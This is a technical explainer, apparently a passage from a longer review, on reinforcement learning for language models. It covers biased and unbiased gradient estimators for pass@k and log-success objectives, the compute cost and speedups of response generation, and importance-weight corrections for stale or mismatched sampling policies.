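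For example, suppose the reward is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The logarithm of the mean reward is log 2 = 0.693. On average, the logarithm of one sampled reward is 0.549, and the logarithm of the mean of two is 0.621, so doubling the sample roughly halves the bias. The problem is worse when the reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. If each response is right with probability 0.2, four responses are all wrong 41% of the time, and the estimate is then log 0, which is minus infinity.

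The same problem arises with other nonlinear functions, such as the reciprocal of the standard deviation. This is why GRPO's weights depend on the group size.

### Best of k

A nonlinear objective can still have an unbiased estimate if it is the expected value of a function of several independent responses. For example, the best-of-k objective is the expected highest reward among k independent responses. When each response is scored only as right or wrong, this objective is usually called pass@k. It equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability that at least one of k responses is right, where p is the probability that a single response is right.

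*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats the k responses as a single random draw. The score of that draw is the sum of the k individual scores, so multiplying this sum by the highest reward gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected highest reward. The estimate's variance grows in proportion to k because the scores are summed rather than averaged.

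A leave-one-out baseline reduces the variance without adding bias. It multiplies each response's score by the highest reward in the group minus the highest reward among the other responses. Only the best response can get a nonzero multiplier, equal to its reward minus the second-highest reward. In the two-response example with p = 0.2 and k = 4, the baseline lowers the variance from 0.27 to 0.15, but the typical error is still larger than the true gradient of 0.328.

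Subtracting the average multiplier as well would reduce the noise further, but it changes the objective. Tang and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is an unbiased gradient for the best of k − 1 responses. With k = 4, training would maximise the best of three responses instead of the best of four, which is not a serious problem.

If training samples more than k responses per prompt, the estimator can use every possible set of k. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹∇p. For each correct response, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, estimate the factor (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ as the fraction of possible sets of k − 1 other responses that contain only wrong ones. With 16 responses and k = 4, a correct response's multiplier, which is k times this fraction, is 3.2 if two responses are correct and 0.49 if eight are. Wrong responses have a multiplier of zero, whereas the basic estimator also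 reinforces wrong responses that share a group with a correct one.

### The logarithm of the success rate

Another possible objective is the average of log p over prompts, where p is the probability that the model's response is correct. Its gradient on one prompt is ∇p/p, so a prompt with p = 0.02 gets 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.5. If each prompt has only one correct response, maximizing this objective is the same as minimizing the ordinary loss for training a model to imitate that response.

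The gradient of log p is also the average score of the policy's correct responses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes the MaxRL estimator, which averages the scores of the correct responses in the group and returns zero if there are none. It differs from REINFORCE only in dividing by the number of correct responses instead of the total number of responses.

This estimator is biased for log p, because it returns zero when all N responses are wrong. When at least one is correct, its expected value is ∇p/p. The overall expected value is therefore

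(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) ∇p/p = [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹] ∇p.

The k-th term in the brackets, times ∇p, is the gradient of pass@k divided by k, so the estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the sum of pass@k/k over k from 1 to N. With N = 1 this sum is the average success rate, and as N grows its gradient approaches that of log p. Sampling more responses therefore changes the objective, in addition to the usual reduction in noise. The recommended implementation subtracts the group's average score and skips groups with no correct response, which stops the sum at N − 1.

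| Success rate p | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for pass@8 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Weight for MaxRL with N = 8 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight for log p | 50 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 |

No choice of multipliers can remove the bias for log p. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) points out that N samples can give unbiased estimates only of polynomials of limited degree. The probability of each possible number of correct responses is a polynomial in p, so the expected weight is also a polynomial. For log p, the expected weight would have to equal 1/p, which is impossible because 1/p grows without bound as p approaches zero, while a polynomial stays finite.

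This argument assumes a fixed number of responses. Davis and Recht avoid that assumption by sampling until a chosen number of responses are correct and averaging their scores, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p. At p = 0.02, this takes an average of 50 responses for each correct one, and sampling never finishes if the policy cannot solve the prompt.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to graded rewards between 0 and 1. Its objective is the logarithm of the probability that a response's reward clears a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. The gradient is the same kind of sum, with best-of-k in place of pass@k.

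### Choosing the objective on purpose

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. If the policy can represent any distribution, every increasing function of p is maximized by a policy that solves every prompt. They compare the choice to picking a standard loss for a classifier, where the best option varies by task.

But a real model can't solve every prompt, and then the choice affects where training ends. Fan considers a class of problems that the model cannot tell apart, where the correct answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. The model has to give the same probabilities to every problem in the class. The best policies under four objectives are:

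| Objective | Probability of answering A | Success in one attempt | Success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of p | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Average of arcsin √p | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Average of log p | 0.70 | 58% | 92% |
| Best of four | 0.57 | 53% | 94% |

If a user sees only one response, maximising p is right. If a program can try several responses and check them, as with code that has to pass tests, maximising log p or the best of four is much better, while arcsin √p doesn't help. The policy that maximises log p also keeps the correct proportions, so a majority vote over many samples is still right 70% of the time. MaxRL with a finite group only partly keeps these proportions. In Fan's example with three answers that are correct 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the time, MaxRL with eight responses gives the rarest answer a probability of about 1%.

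Fan observed something similar in real training. After 150 steps of GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts, sampled at a lower temperature, stayed at 83.6%. On harder competition problems, that share fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

The MaxRL experiments suggest that a different objective can help even when the model gets only one attempt. A small model trained on a million mazes did better with MaxRL and 4 responses per maze than with leave-one-out and 128 responses. On mathematics, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did as well or better in single attempts when trained with MaxRL than with GRPO. With repeated attempts and a perfect checker, they needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same success rate. A 360-million-parameter model learned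 more slowly at first with MaxRL than with the other methods, and overtook them only after about 30 passes through the data. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean, as MaxRL does, and dividing by the standard deviation, but this comes from early runs that were not a controlled comparison.

All of this assumes the reward is right. Suppose the policy cannot solve a prompt, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its responses. The prompt gets a weight of 100 under the log objective and about 15 under MaxRL with 16 responses, compared with 2 for a prompt that the policy really solves half the time. Best-of-k has a similar weakness with a learned reward, because the highest of k rewards is more likely than a typical one to be an overestimate. For RLHF, where the reward model is unreliable and people usually see one response, the plain average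 is a sensible default.

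## What does it cost to draw fresh responses from the current policy?

On-policy training needs new responses after every update because the policy has changed, whereas supervised training can keep reusing the same texts. In reinforcement learning for language models, generating the responses often takes longer than the rest of the training step.

### One training step

In *synchronous* training, each stage of a step finishes before the next one begins. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, goes through the stages in detail. With some of them merged, they are:

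1. Generate: the policy writes G responses to each of B prompts.
2. Score: the reward model rates each response, and the policy and the reference compute its log-probability.
3. Compute advantages: the program subtracts a baseline from each reward. (The result is called the advantage.)
4. Update: backpropagation produces the gradient, and the optimiser changes the parameters.
5. Copy weights: many systems generate with one program and train with another, so the new parameters have to reach the generating program before the next batch can start.

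Only generation has to proceed token by token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes this in terms of depth, the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Depth grows in proportion to response length for generation but not for scoring. The reward model and the reference model don't depend on each other's output, so they can run in parallel.

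Computing advantages takes almost no time, though a group's baseline can't be computed until all of its rewards are available. Copying weights usually takes seconds. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured 5.5 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 9.4 seconds for one with 32 billion, over a fast link between two clusters. Over an ordinary network connection, the larger model took 30 seconds.

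Generation also makes poor use of GPUs, the processors that run these models, because a GPU has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory to produce one token. The 32-billion-parameter model in Gao and colleagues' test occupies 61 gigabytes, and their H800 GPUs read 3.35 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 18 milliseconds. At that rate, a response of 32,000 tokens takes nearly ten minutes on one GPU. Large batches are efficient because the GPU can add a token to many responses during the same read. Splitting the model across several GPUs shortens each read, whereas adding copies of the model only lets more responses be generated at the same time.

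### A budget for one batch

Hugging Face works out the cost of a batch of 512 responses (64 prompts with eight responses each) from a 32-billion-parameter model. One H100 GPU generates about 1,200 tokens per second with this model, counting all responses together. If every response has 32,000 tokens, then

512 × 32,000 = 16.4 million tokens, and 16.4 million / 1,200 ≈ 13,650 seconds, or 3.8 hours.

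Hugging Face rounds the total down to 16 million tokens and gets 3.7 hours. Eight GPUs would need about 28 minutes if throughput grows in proportion to the number of GPUs. At this rate, generating the batches for 400 updates would take 63 days on one GPU or eight days on eight. Shorter responses and smaller models take much less time. On one GPU, the same batch takes 14 minutes with 2,000-token responses, and 45 minutes with full-length responses and a 7-billion-parameter model.

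The budget assumes that every response reaches 32,000 tokens, although response lengths vary in real batches. If the average were 4,000, eight GPUs could in principle generate all the tokens in under four minutes. But if even one response ran to 32,000, the batch would still take nearly ten minutes, and most of the hardware would be idle for the second half of that time.

### Waiting for the longest response

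Such batches are normal. *SortedRL* (2026) describes one with 512 responses, of which 80% end within 3,000 tokens while 5% can run to the length limit. Chat responses are shorter but also vary a lot. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a median response length of 378 tokens and a 95th percentile of 1,373 across a million conversations with 25 language models. They also recorded how throughput falls as responses finish. One copy of their model produced 1,453 tokens per second with 24 responses in progress, while another produced 103 with only one left.

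Adding hardware does little about this. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, generating 8,192 responses at a time with a mean length of 2,400 tokens and a maximum of 30,000. Going from 64 to 128 GPUs cut the time for everything except generation from 8.0 minutes to 5.5. Generation took almost 15 minutes in both cases, so twice the hardware made the whole step only 1.13 times faster. (Each of these steps spread the cost of generation over 16 parameter updates, only the first of which used fresh responses.)

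### How much of the step is generation?

Hu and colleagues put generation at 50% to 80% of a synchronous step, but that range comes from earlier work. Their own figures are 65% on 64 GPUs and 73% on 128. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed two mathematics runs at NVIDIA, one starting from a model that already produced long reasoning and one from a base model that learned to. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports timings for a small project that trained Cantonese reasoning models. These runs and Gao and colleagues' compare as follows:

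| Training run | Parameters | Response length (tokens) | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 64 GPUs | 32 billion | Mean 2,400, maximum 30,000 | 65% |
| Hu and colleagues, 128 GPUs | 32 billion | Mean 2,400, maximum 30,000 | 73% |
| Iso and colleagues, base model | 8 billion | Short at first, then long reasoning | 66% |
| Iso and colleagues, reasoning model | 8 billion | Long reasoning throughout | 72% |
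| *CantoneseLLM v2*, second stage | 30 billion (3 billion active per token) | Mean 3,700, maximum 16,384 | 87% |
| Gao and colleagues, programming tasks | 8 billion | Context of up to 32,000 | 54% |

The share of time spent on generation depends heavily on response length. In the first stage of the Cantonese project, when responses were shorter, generation took only 23% of the time for the same model. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. Gao and colleagues' share is low for a different reason. Their model repaired software by running commands in a simulated computer, and starting these computers took 15% of the step's time.

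All of these runs trained models on reasoning or programming tasks. Figures for preference-based RLHF are scarcer. Wang and colleagues report that generation takes more than 68% of the time, but they don't name the model behind that figure. *OPPO* (2025) reports that generation uses less than 40% of the GPUs' capacity in RLHF with PPO and a reward model.

Reinforcement learning with fresh responses can take much more compute than the rest of post-training. In the Cantonese project, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, while further pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation together took 327.

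### Faster sampling from the same distribution

Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 ways to make generation more efficient. They argue that researchers often confuse very different claims about the resulting gradient. Some methods provably still sample from the current policy. Others give an unbiased gradient of a modified objective. For many, the only evidence is that test scores did not drop noticeably.

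Moving unfinished responses between GPUs is one of the provably safe methods, because it changes which GPU generates the rest of a response without affecting the content. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one copy of the model had 24 unfinished responses and another had one. Moving five responses from the first copy to the second raised total throughput from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second.

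*Speculative decoding* speeds up generation. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the policy scores them all in one forward pass, as it can with any existing text. The program accepts or rejects each token in order and discards everything after the first rejection.

The acceptance rule preserves the policy's distribution exactly. Suppose the policy gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it probability q. If the draft model proposes the token, the program accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. The token is therefore proposed and accepted with probability min(p, q). After a rejection, the program draws a replacement with probability proportional to p − min(p, q). Summed over all tokens, p − min(p, q) equals the probability of a rejection, so replacements add exactly p − min(p, q) to the token's probability, bringing the total to p.

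In the two-response example, the policy gives A probability 0.2, and a draft model might give it 0.5. The program then accepts every drafted B but only 40% of drafted A's, and replaces each rejected A with B. It therefore outputs A with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which matches the policy. A bad draft model wastes time but introduces no bias, as long as the program computes the loss and the KL penalty from the policy's probabilities and not the draft model's.

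### How much speculative decoding saves

Iso and colleagues tested this on their two mathematics runs:

| | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, ordinary | 100.0 s | 133.6 s |
| Generation, speculative | 56.6 s | 87.0 s |
| Whole step, ordinary | 151.2 s | 185.3 s |
| Whole step, speculative | 107.5 s | 137.4 s |

Generation sped up by factors of 1.8 and 1.5, but the whole step sped up by factors of only 1.41 and 1.35. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition followed nearly the same curve with and without speculation, as the theory predicts.

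The gap between the two speedups follows from generation's share of the step. Suppose generation takes a share s of the time and becomes a times faster. A step that used to take one unit of time now takes s/a + (1 − s), so the speedup is

1 / (s/a + 1 − s).

By Amdahl's law, the speedup approaches an upper limit of 1/(1 − s) as a grows. For the base model, s is 0.66, so even instant generation would make the step only 3.0 times faster. For the reasoning model, the limit is 3.6 times.

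The formula can also be used to estimate generation's share of training time from measured speedups. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with responses of at most 2,048 tokens. On chat prompts, their system made generation 2.10 times faster on average and the whole of training 1.47 times faster, which implies that generation had taken about 61% of the time. On school mathematics, the speedups were 2.17 and 1.42, which implies about 55%. These rough figures suggest that generation takes more than half of training time even when responses are short.

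Longer drafts don't necessarily speed up generation. In Iso and colleagues' base-model run, each check of a three-token draft yielded 3.3 tokens on average, including one that the policy itself produces during the check, but generation was only 1.8 times faster because drafting and checking both take time. Seven-token drafts yielded 5.1 tokens per check, but the speedup fell to 1.2. For the reasoning model, drafts of five or more tokens were slower than ordinary generation. A draft model trained on general chat gave the reasoning model a speedup of 1.19, compared with 1.53 for one trained on the policy's own answers to the training problems.

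Checking drafted tokens adds the least time when few responses remain unfinished, because the GPU then has spare capacity, so speculative decoding is most useful for the last responses to finish. Wang and colleagues adjust the draft length to the number of unfinished responses. In their test, ordinary speculative decoding raised generation throughput by a factor of 1.18. Adjusting the draft length brought this to 1.95, and also moving responses between GPUs brought it to 2.32.

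For a model with 235 billion parameters, Iso and colleagues report only simulations. In the best synchronous case, on 512 GPUs, the whole step runs 2.2 times faster. Their headline projection, a 2.5-times speedup on 2,048 GPUs, combines speculation with training on responses up to two policy versions old, so it doesn't apply to strictly fresh sampling. They present these figures as upper limits.

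### Cutting responses short

Lowering the limit on response length saves time but changes the objective. If generation always stops at 8,000 tokens, the batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average reward for responses cut off at that length. Gholipour and colleagues cite DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model whose developers raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens during training. The run took 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at the full limit throughout. Because the last stage uses the limit the developers want, the earlier objectives only have to move the policy in a useful direction.

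A program can also stop individual responses that look likely to fail, as the method ESPO does. ESPO gives each stopped response the reward for a failure. According to Gholipour and colleagues, it cut generated tokens by more than 20%, and 2.7% of the stopped responses would have succeeded. The model scored 46.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 42.4% when the program stopped the same share of responses at random. Choosing which responses to stop therefore helped, but the policy is trained to satisfy the stopping rule as well as the reward.

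### Keeping whichever responses finish first

Another way to avoid stragglers is to start more responses than the batch needs and keep only the first ones to finish, as in the single-stream method's simulation. This biases the batch towards short responses, and the bias can be large.

Suppose the policy writes a short response half the time and a long one half the time. Short responses are correct 40% of the time and long ones 80%, so the true average reward is 0.6. Short responses always finish first, which gives:

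| Started | Kept | Short responses among those kept | Expected estimate of the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 86% | 0.45 |
| 512 | 256 | 98% | 0.41 |

A larger batch makes the bias worse, because it becomes more certain that there are enough short responses to fill the batch.

Keeping only the responses that finish first also biases the gradient. Let the probability of a long response be σ(φ), currently 0.5. The true gradient for φ is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.1, so training should make long responses more common. If the program starts two responses, keeps the first to finish and uses no baseline, the expected gradient is −0.05, so training makes long responses rarer. With 512 started, 256 kept and the group mean as baseline, the gradient is positive again but only about 0.007, because hardly any long responses are left to compare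 with the short ones.

*RollPacker* (2025) warns that leaving out long prompts distorts the training distribution. In most rounds, its proposed system starts 25% more prompts than it needs, with 25% more responses to each, and keeps the first prompts and responses to finish. It defers the slow prompts to an occasional long round. No prompt disappears from training, but a prompt kept in a short round still loses its slowest responses, so the bias in the example remains in a milder form. Gholipour and colleagues classify RollPacker as a scheduling method and note that rescheduling leaves the learning signal unchanged only if the same responses stay in the same groups. The short rounds do not meet this condition because they drop responses.

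The same bias can arise by accident if a system restarts interrupted responses from the prompt, which is the simplest way to handle interruptions from other jobs on shared hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rejects restarting because short responses are more likely to finish without an interruption. If every 1,000 tokens carry a 10% risk of interruption, a 1,000-token response finishes uninterrupted 90% of the time and a 10,000-token response only 35%, so restarting would over-represent the short response relative to the long one by a factor of 2.6. DeepSeek's system saves the tokens generated so far and continues from there.

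Systems that generate and train at the same time face the problem mainly at the beginning, when only short responses have had time to finish. To counter this, the system described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) generates several batches' worth of responses before the first update, sorts them by length and fills each batch with one response from every length range.

### Pausing and resuming long responses

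A program can save unfinished responses and let the updated policy continue them in the next step, instead of discarding them. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts 512 responses, stops when 256 have finished and resumes the others first in the next round. Training eventually includes the long responses, so it has no permanent bias towards short ones. But a resumed response begins under one policy and ends under another, so its distribution can differ from that of either policy.

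Suppose the old policy starts with a certain method 80% of the time and reaches the right answer in 30% of those cases. The new policy starts with the method only 20% of the time but then succeeds in 60% of cases. The old policy therefore writes a correct response with this method 24% of the time, and the new one 12%. If the old policy writes the beginning of each response and the new one finishes it, the rate is 48%, four times the new policy's own rate. An importance weight can correct for this if the system has stored the probability with which it drew each token.

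In APRIL, tokens from earlier policies made up about 40% of a typical batch. Zhou and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Throughput rose by 24% to 44% with GRPO and by 8% to 11% with DAPO. Most of the accuracy curves were nearly identical to those from ordinary training, and some ended higher. Quality held up in these experiments, but by Gholipour and colleagues' standard, that does not guarantee that it always will.

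Another option, which Gholipour and colleagues attribute to Kimi k1.5, is to train only on the newest segment of a resumed response. The current policy generated those tokens, but they follow an opening that it might no longer generate.

Hu and colleagues' system, DORA, generates each response with a single policy. It keeps old versions of the policy running until their long responses are complete, while the newest version starts on other prompts. On 64 GPUs, a step took 14.7 minutes with DORA, 17.4 with pausing and resuming, and 22.9 with synchronous training. Over 100 steps, reward per step rose about as fast with DORA as with synchronous training. It rose more slowly with pausing and resuming, a less favourable result for that method than Zhou and colleagues'. The policy behind a DORA response can be several versions old, and when Hu and colleagues raised the permitted age from one version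 to three, the reward rose somewhat more slowly.

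## What goes wrong when responses come from an older or slightly different policy?

Systems that generate and train at the same time keep their hardware busy, but the policy has changed by the time they train on a response. Suppose that, in the two-response example, the current policy gives A probability 0.2, but an older copy that gave A only 0.1 generated the batch. With rewards of 2 and 1 and no baseline, the score-function estimate averages

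0.1 × 2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.02,

whereas the true gradient is 0.16. Training would make the better response rarer. The current policy's scores average to zero only over its own responses, and over the older copy's responses they average −0.1. A leave-one-out baseline would raise the average estimate to 0.09, which has the right sign but is only a little over half the true gradient.

### Where the mismatch comes from

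The *sampler*, μ, is the distribution that generated a response. Several ordinary features of training make it differ from the current policy. The simplest is using one batch for several updates. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split large batches into 2, 4 or 8 parts and updated the policy after each part, so only the first update used responses from the current policy.

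Asynchronous training is another source of mismatch. The number of updates between generating a response and training on it is its *lag*, or staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while a finished response waits in a pool. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derive a formula for the average. If generation is slower than training, it is about

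C × M / N + ρ,

where C is the number of responses in progress at once, N is the number per update, M is the average length of a group's longest response divided by the average length of all responses, and ρ is generation speed divided by training speed. With C = 120, N = 240, M = 1.42 and ρ = 0.63, the formula gives 1.34 updates, and the measured lag was 1.26. The average response length drops out because longer responses slow down generation and updates equally. Across six real runs, the average lag was between 1.3 and 3.6 updates. Dong and colleagues also found that discarding responses above a fixed lag favours short ones, much as keeping the first responses to finish does.

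Even a fresh response can come from a slightly different policy, because the separate programs that generate text and compute gradients round numbers differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the generation program gave "that" a higher probability than a colon and a line break, while the training program, with the same parameters, did the reverse. For most tokens the two programs' probabilities are almost identical, but the largest difference in log-probability in a batch can be near 1, which means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks ("experts") for each token, because a rounding difference can change which experts they use.

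Developers may also change the sampling on purpose. *Top-p* sampling keeps only the most probable next tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This avoids very unlikely tokens, which are often mistakes.

### Importance weights

We can correct for the sampler by multiplying each response's contribution by its importance weight, w = π_θ(y|x) / μ(y|x). For a given prompt, the expected value is then

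Σ_y μ(y|x) × [π_θ(y|x) / μ(y|x)] × f_θ(x, y) × score = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) × f_θ(x, y) × score.

The sampler's probabilities cancel, leaving the gradient for that prompt. Averaging over prompts gives ∇J, as with fresh responses. In the example, A's weight is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and B's is 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, and the expected estimate is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16. The weighted scores average to zero again, so a baseline that doesn't depend on the response adds no bias.

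The proof requires *coverage*, meaning that the sampler can produce every response that the current policy can. An older copy of the policy normally meets this condition because a softmax gives every token some probability. Top-p sampling breaks it. With a threshold of 0.75 and p = 0.2, top-p always returns B, because B's probability of 0.8 exceeds the threshold. B's weight is 0.8/1, so with rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, every response gives an estimate of −0.16. The estimate omits A's contribution of +0.32, and a larger batch can't recover it because A never appears.

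Even a mild truncation threshold can exclude a lot of long responses. If truncation removes 0.1% of the probability at every token, the 1,000-token responses that can still be sampled account for only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the policy's probability.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) stored the set of tokens that truncation kept at each position. During training, it applied the same mask to the current policy, so the sampling and current distributions covered the same tokens. In the example, the masked policy always chooses B, so B's score is zero. Such a response contributes no update, which is better than a wrong update, but the gradient is that of the masked policy, not the full one. DeepSeek reports that top-p sampling with stored masks helped keep the model's language consistent, but gives no measurements.

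### The cost for long responses

The weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences accumulate. A common measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has weight 10 and the others have weight 1, the effective sample size falls to 169/103 ≈ 1.6. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weighted estimate is about as noisy as a plain average over a number of fresh responses equal to the effective sample size, provided the weights are only weakly related to the gradients.

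Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its probability typically differs by about 2% between the two policies. Over T tokens, the log of the weight has variance v = 0.0004T. If the log-weight is roughly normal, the average squared weight is eᵛ times the square of the average weight. In a large batch, the effective fraction of the sample is therefore e⁻ᵛ:

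| Response length | Effective fraction | Effective size of a batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.96 | 492 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.67 | 343 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.02 | 9 |

At 10,000 tokens, half the weights are below 0.14, while about one in 44 is above 7.4. The estimate is still unbiased, but a few responses determine most of each update. Halving the standard deviation to 0.01 would raise the effective fraction to 0.37, so reducing the mismatch helps a great deal. Real log-ratios are neither independent nor normal, and a small number of tokens with large discrepancies would make the problem worse.

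### One weight per token

Most methods avoid the product by giving each token its own weight. Let ρ_t be the current policy's probability of token t divided by the sampler's, given the same earlier text. Zheng and colleagues write ρ_t = 1 + δ_t, where δ_t is small, and expand the product:

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… = 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … + products such as δ₁δ₂.

Dropping the products leaves a sum. The derivative of ρ_t is ρ_t times the token's score s_t, so the gradient estimate becomes

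r × (ρ₁s₁ + ρ₂s₂ + ρ₃s₃ + …),

where r is the reward. This is a first-order approximation to the whole-response estimate. It is good if the policies are very close, but a 1,000-token response has about 500,000 pairs of δ's, so tiny differences can still add up.

Token weights correct for differences in how the two policies choose each token, but not for differences in the text before or after it. Suppose a response begins with X or Y, each with probability 0.5 under both policies. Y always leads to a reward of 0.4. After X, the older policy succeeds 30% of the time and the current policy 60%, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With P(X) = σ(φ) as before, the true gradient for φ is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.05. The first token's weight is 1, so the token-level estimate averages 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.025. Training on this estimate makes X less likely because the older policy rarely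 succeeded after it. Whole-response weights would double the contribution of each success after X, which brings the average to the correct 0.05.

Han and Hu describe the token-level estimate as an unbiased gradient of a different objective, in which the current policy chooses each token but the sampler writes the rest. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound the gap between this objective and J. If ε_t is the largest difference between the policies' next-token distributions at position t (measured as the share of probability that would have to move), the gap is at most

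2 × (largest advantage) × (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + …)².

If the largest advantage is 1 and every ε_t is 0.001, the bound is 0.02 for 100 tokens but 2 for 1,000 tokens. A bound of 2 is too loose to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual gap may be far smaller.

### Clipping, truncation and masking

Token weights can also be too noisy. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the numerical mismatch in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Their upper bound on the gradient's noise was more than twenty times as large with exact token weights as with no weights, because the programs disagreed sharply on a few tokens. Developers therefore limit the weights and accept some bias.

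*Truncation* replaces w with the smaller of w and a cap C. *Masking* sets w to zero outside a chosen range. For the older copy in the two-response example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the options are:

| Treatment of A's weight | Weight | Average gradient | Variance from one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 0.16 | 0.230 |
| Truncation at 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.130 |
| Masking above 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

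With fewer than 63 independent responses, truncation gives a lower average squared error than the exact weight. With more, the bias from truncation outweighs the reduction in noise. Masking is harsher here because A is a good response that has recently become more common, which makes its weight large.

PPO uses a rule known as clipping. For a token with advantage a and ratio ρ, it maximises

min( ρ × a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × a ),

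where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once ρ exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once ρ falls below 0.8. If ρ is 1.5 and the advantage is negative, the gradient remains, so training can still undo the change. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, point out that this rule checks only the token that the sampler happened to draw. The probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary can move much further without triggering it.

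DeepSeek added a mask that drops a whole response if its advantage is negative and the average of log(μ/π_θ) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. The sampler's probabilities, μ, come directly from the generation software, so the test covers both staleness and numerical mismatch. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes and can be misled by mistakes it would no longer make.

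Exact weights would nearly eliminate the responses that DeepSeek's mask drops. For a 1,000-token response with an average log(μ/π_θ) of 0.01, the whole-response weight is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, even though a typical token weight is still close to 1. But exact weights would treat good and bad responses alike, whereas the mask drops only bad ones. DeepSeek says the mask stabilised some training runs but reports no numerical comparison.

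### When the reward's zero point matters again

With exact weights, adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Han and Hu show that this stops being true once a program truncates, masks or clips the weights. In the example with a cap of 1.5, the weighted scores average

0.1 × 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.89 × (−0.2) = −0.04

instead of zero. Adding c to both rewards therefore changes the expected gradient from 0.12 to 0.12 − 0.04c. With rewards of 5 and 4, it is −0.04, and training makes the better response rarer. This matters for RLHF because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

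The repair is to estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted score,

E[r × weighted score] − E[r] × E[weighted score],

with both averages taken over the sampler's responses. Adding a constant to r changes both terms equally, so the difference stays the same. In the example it is 0.124 for any zero point. Centring restores the right sign but does not undo the truncation, so the value is still below 0.16.

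With whole-response weights, the leave-one-out baseline gives an unbiased estimate of this covariance, and subtracting the group mean gives the same estimate up to a constant factor. The baseline is not enough with token weights, because the average weighted score can vary with the preceding text in ways that correlate with the reward.

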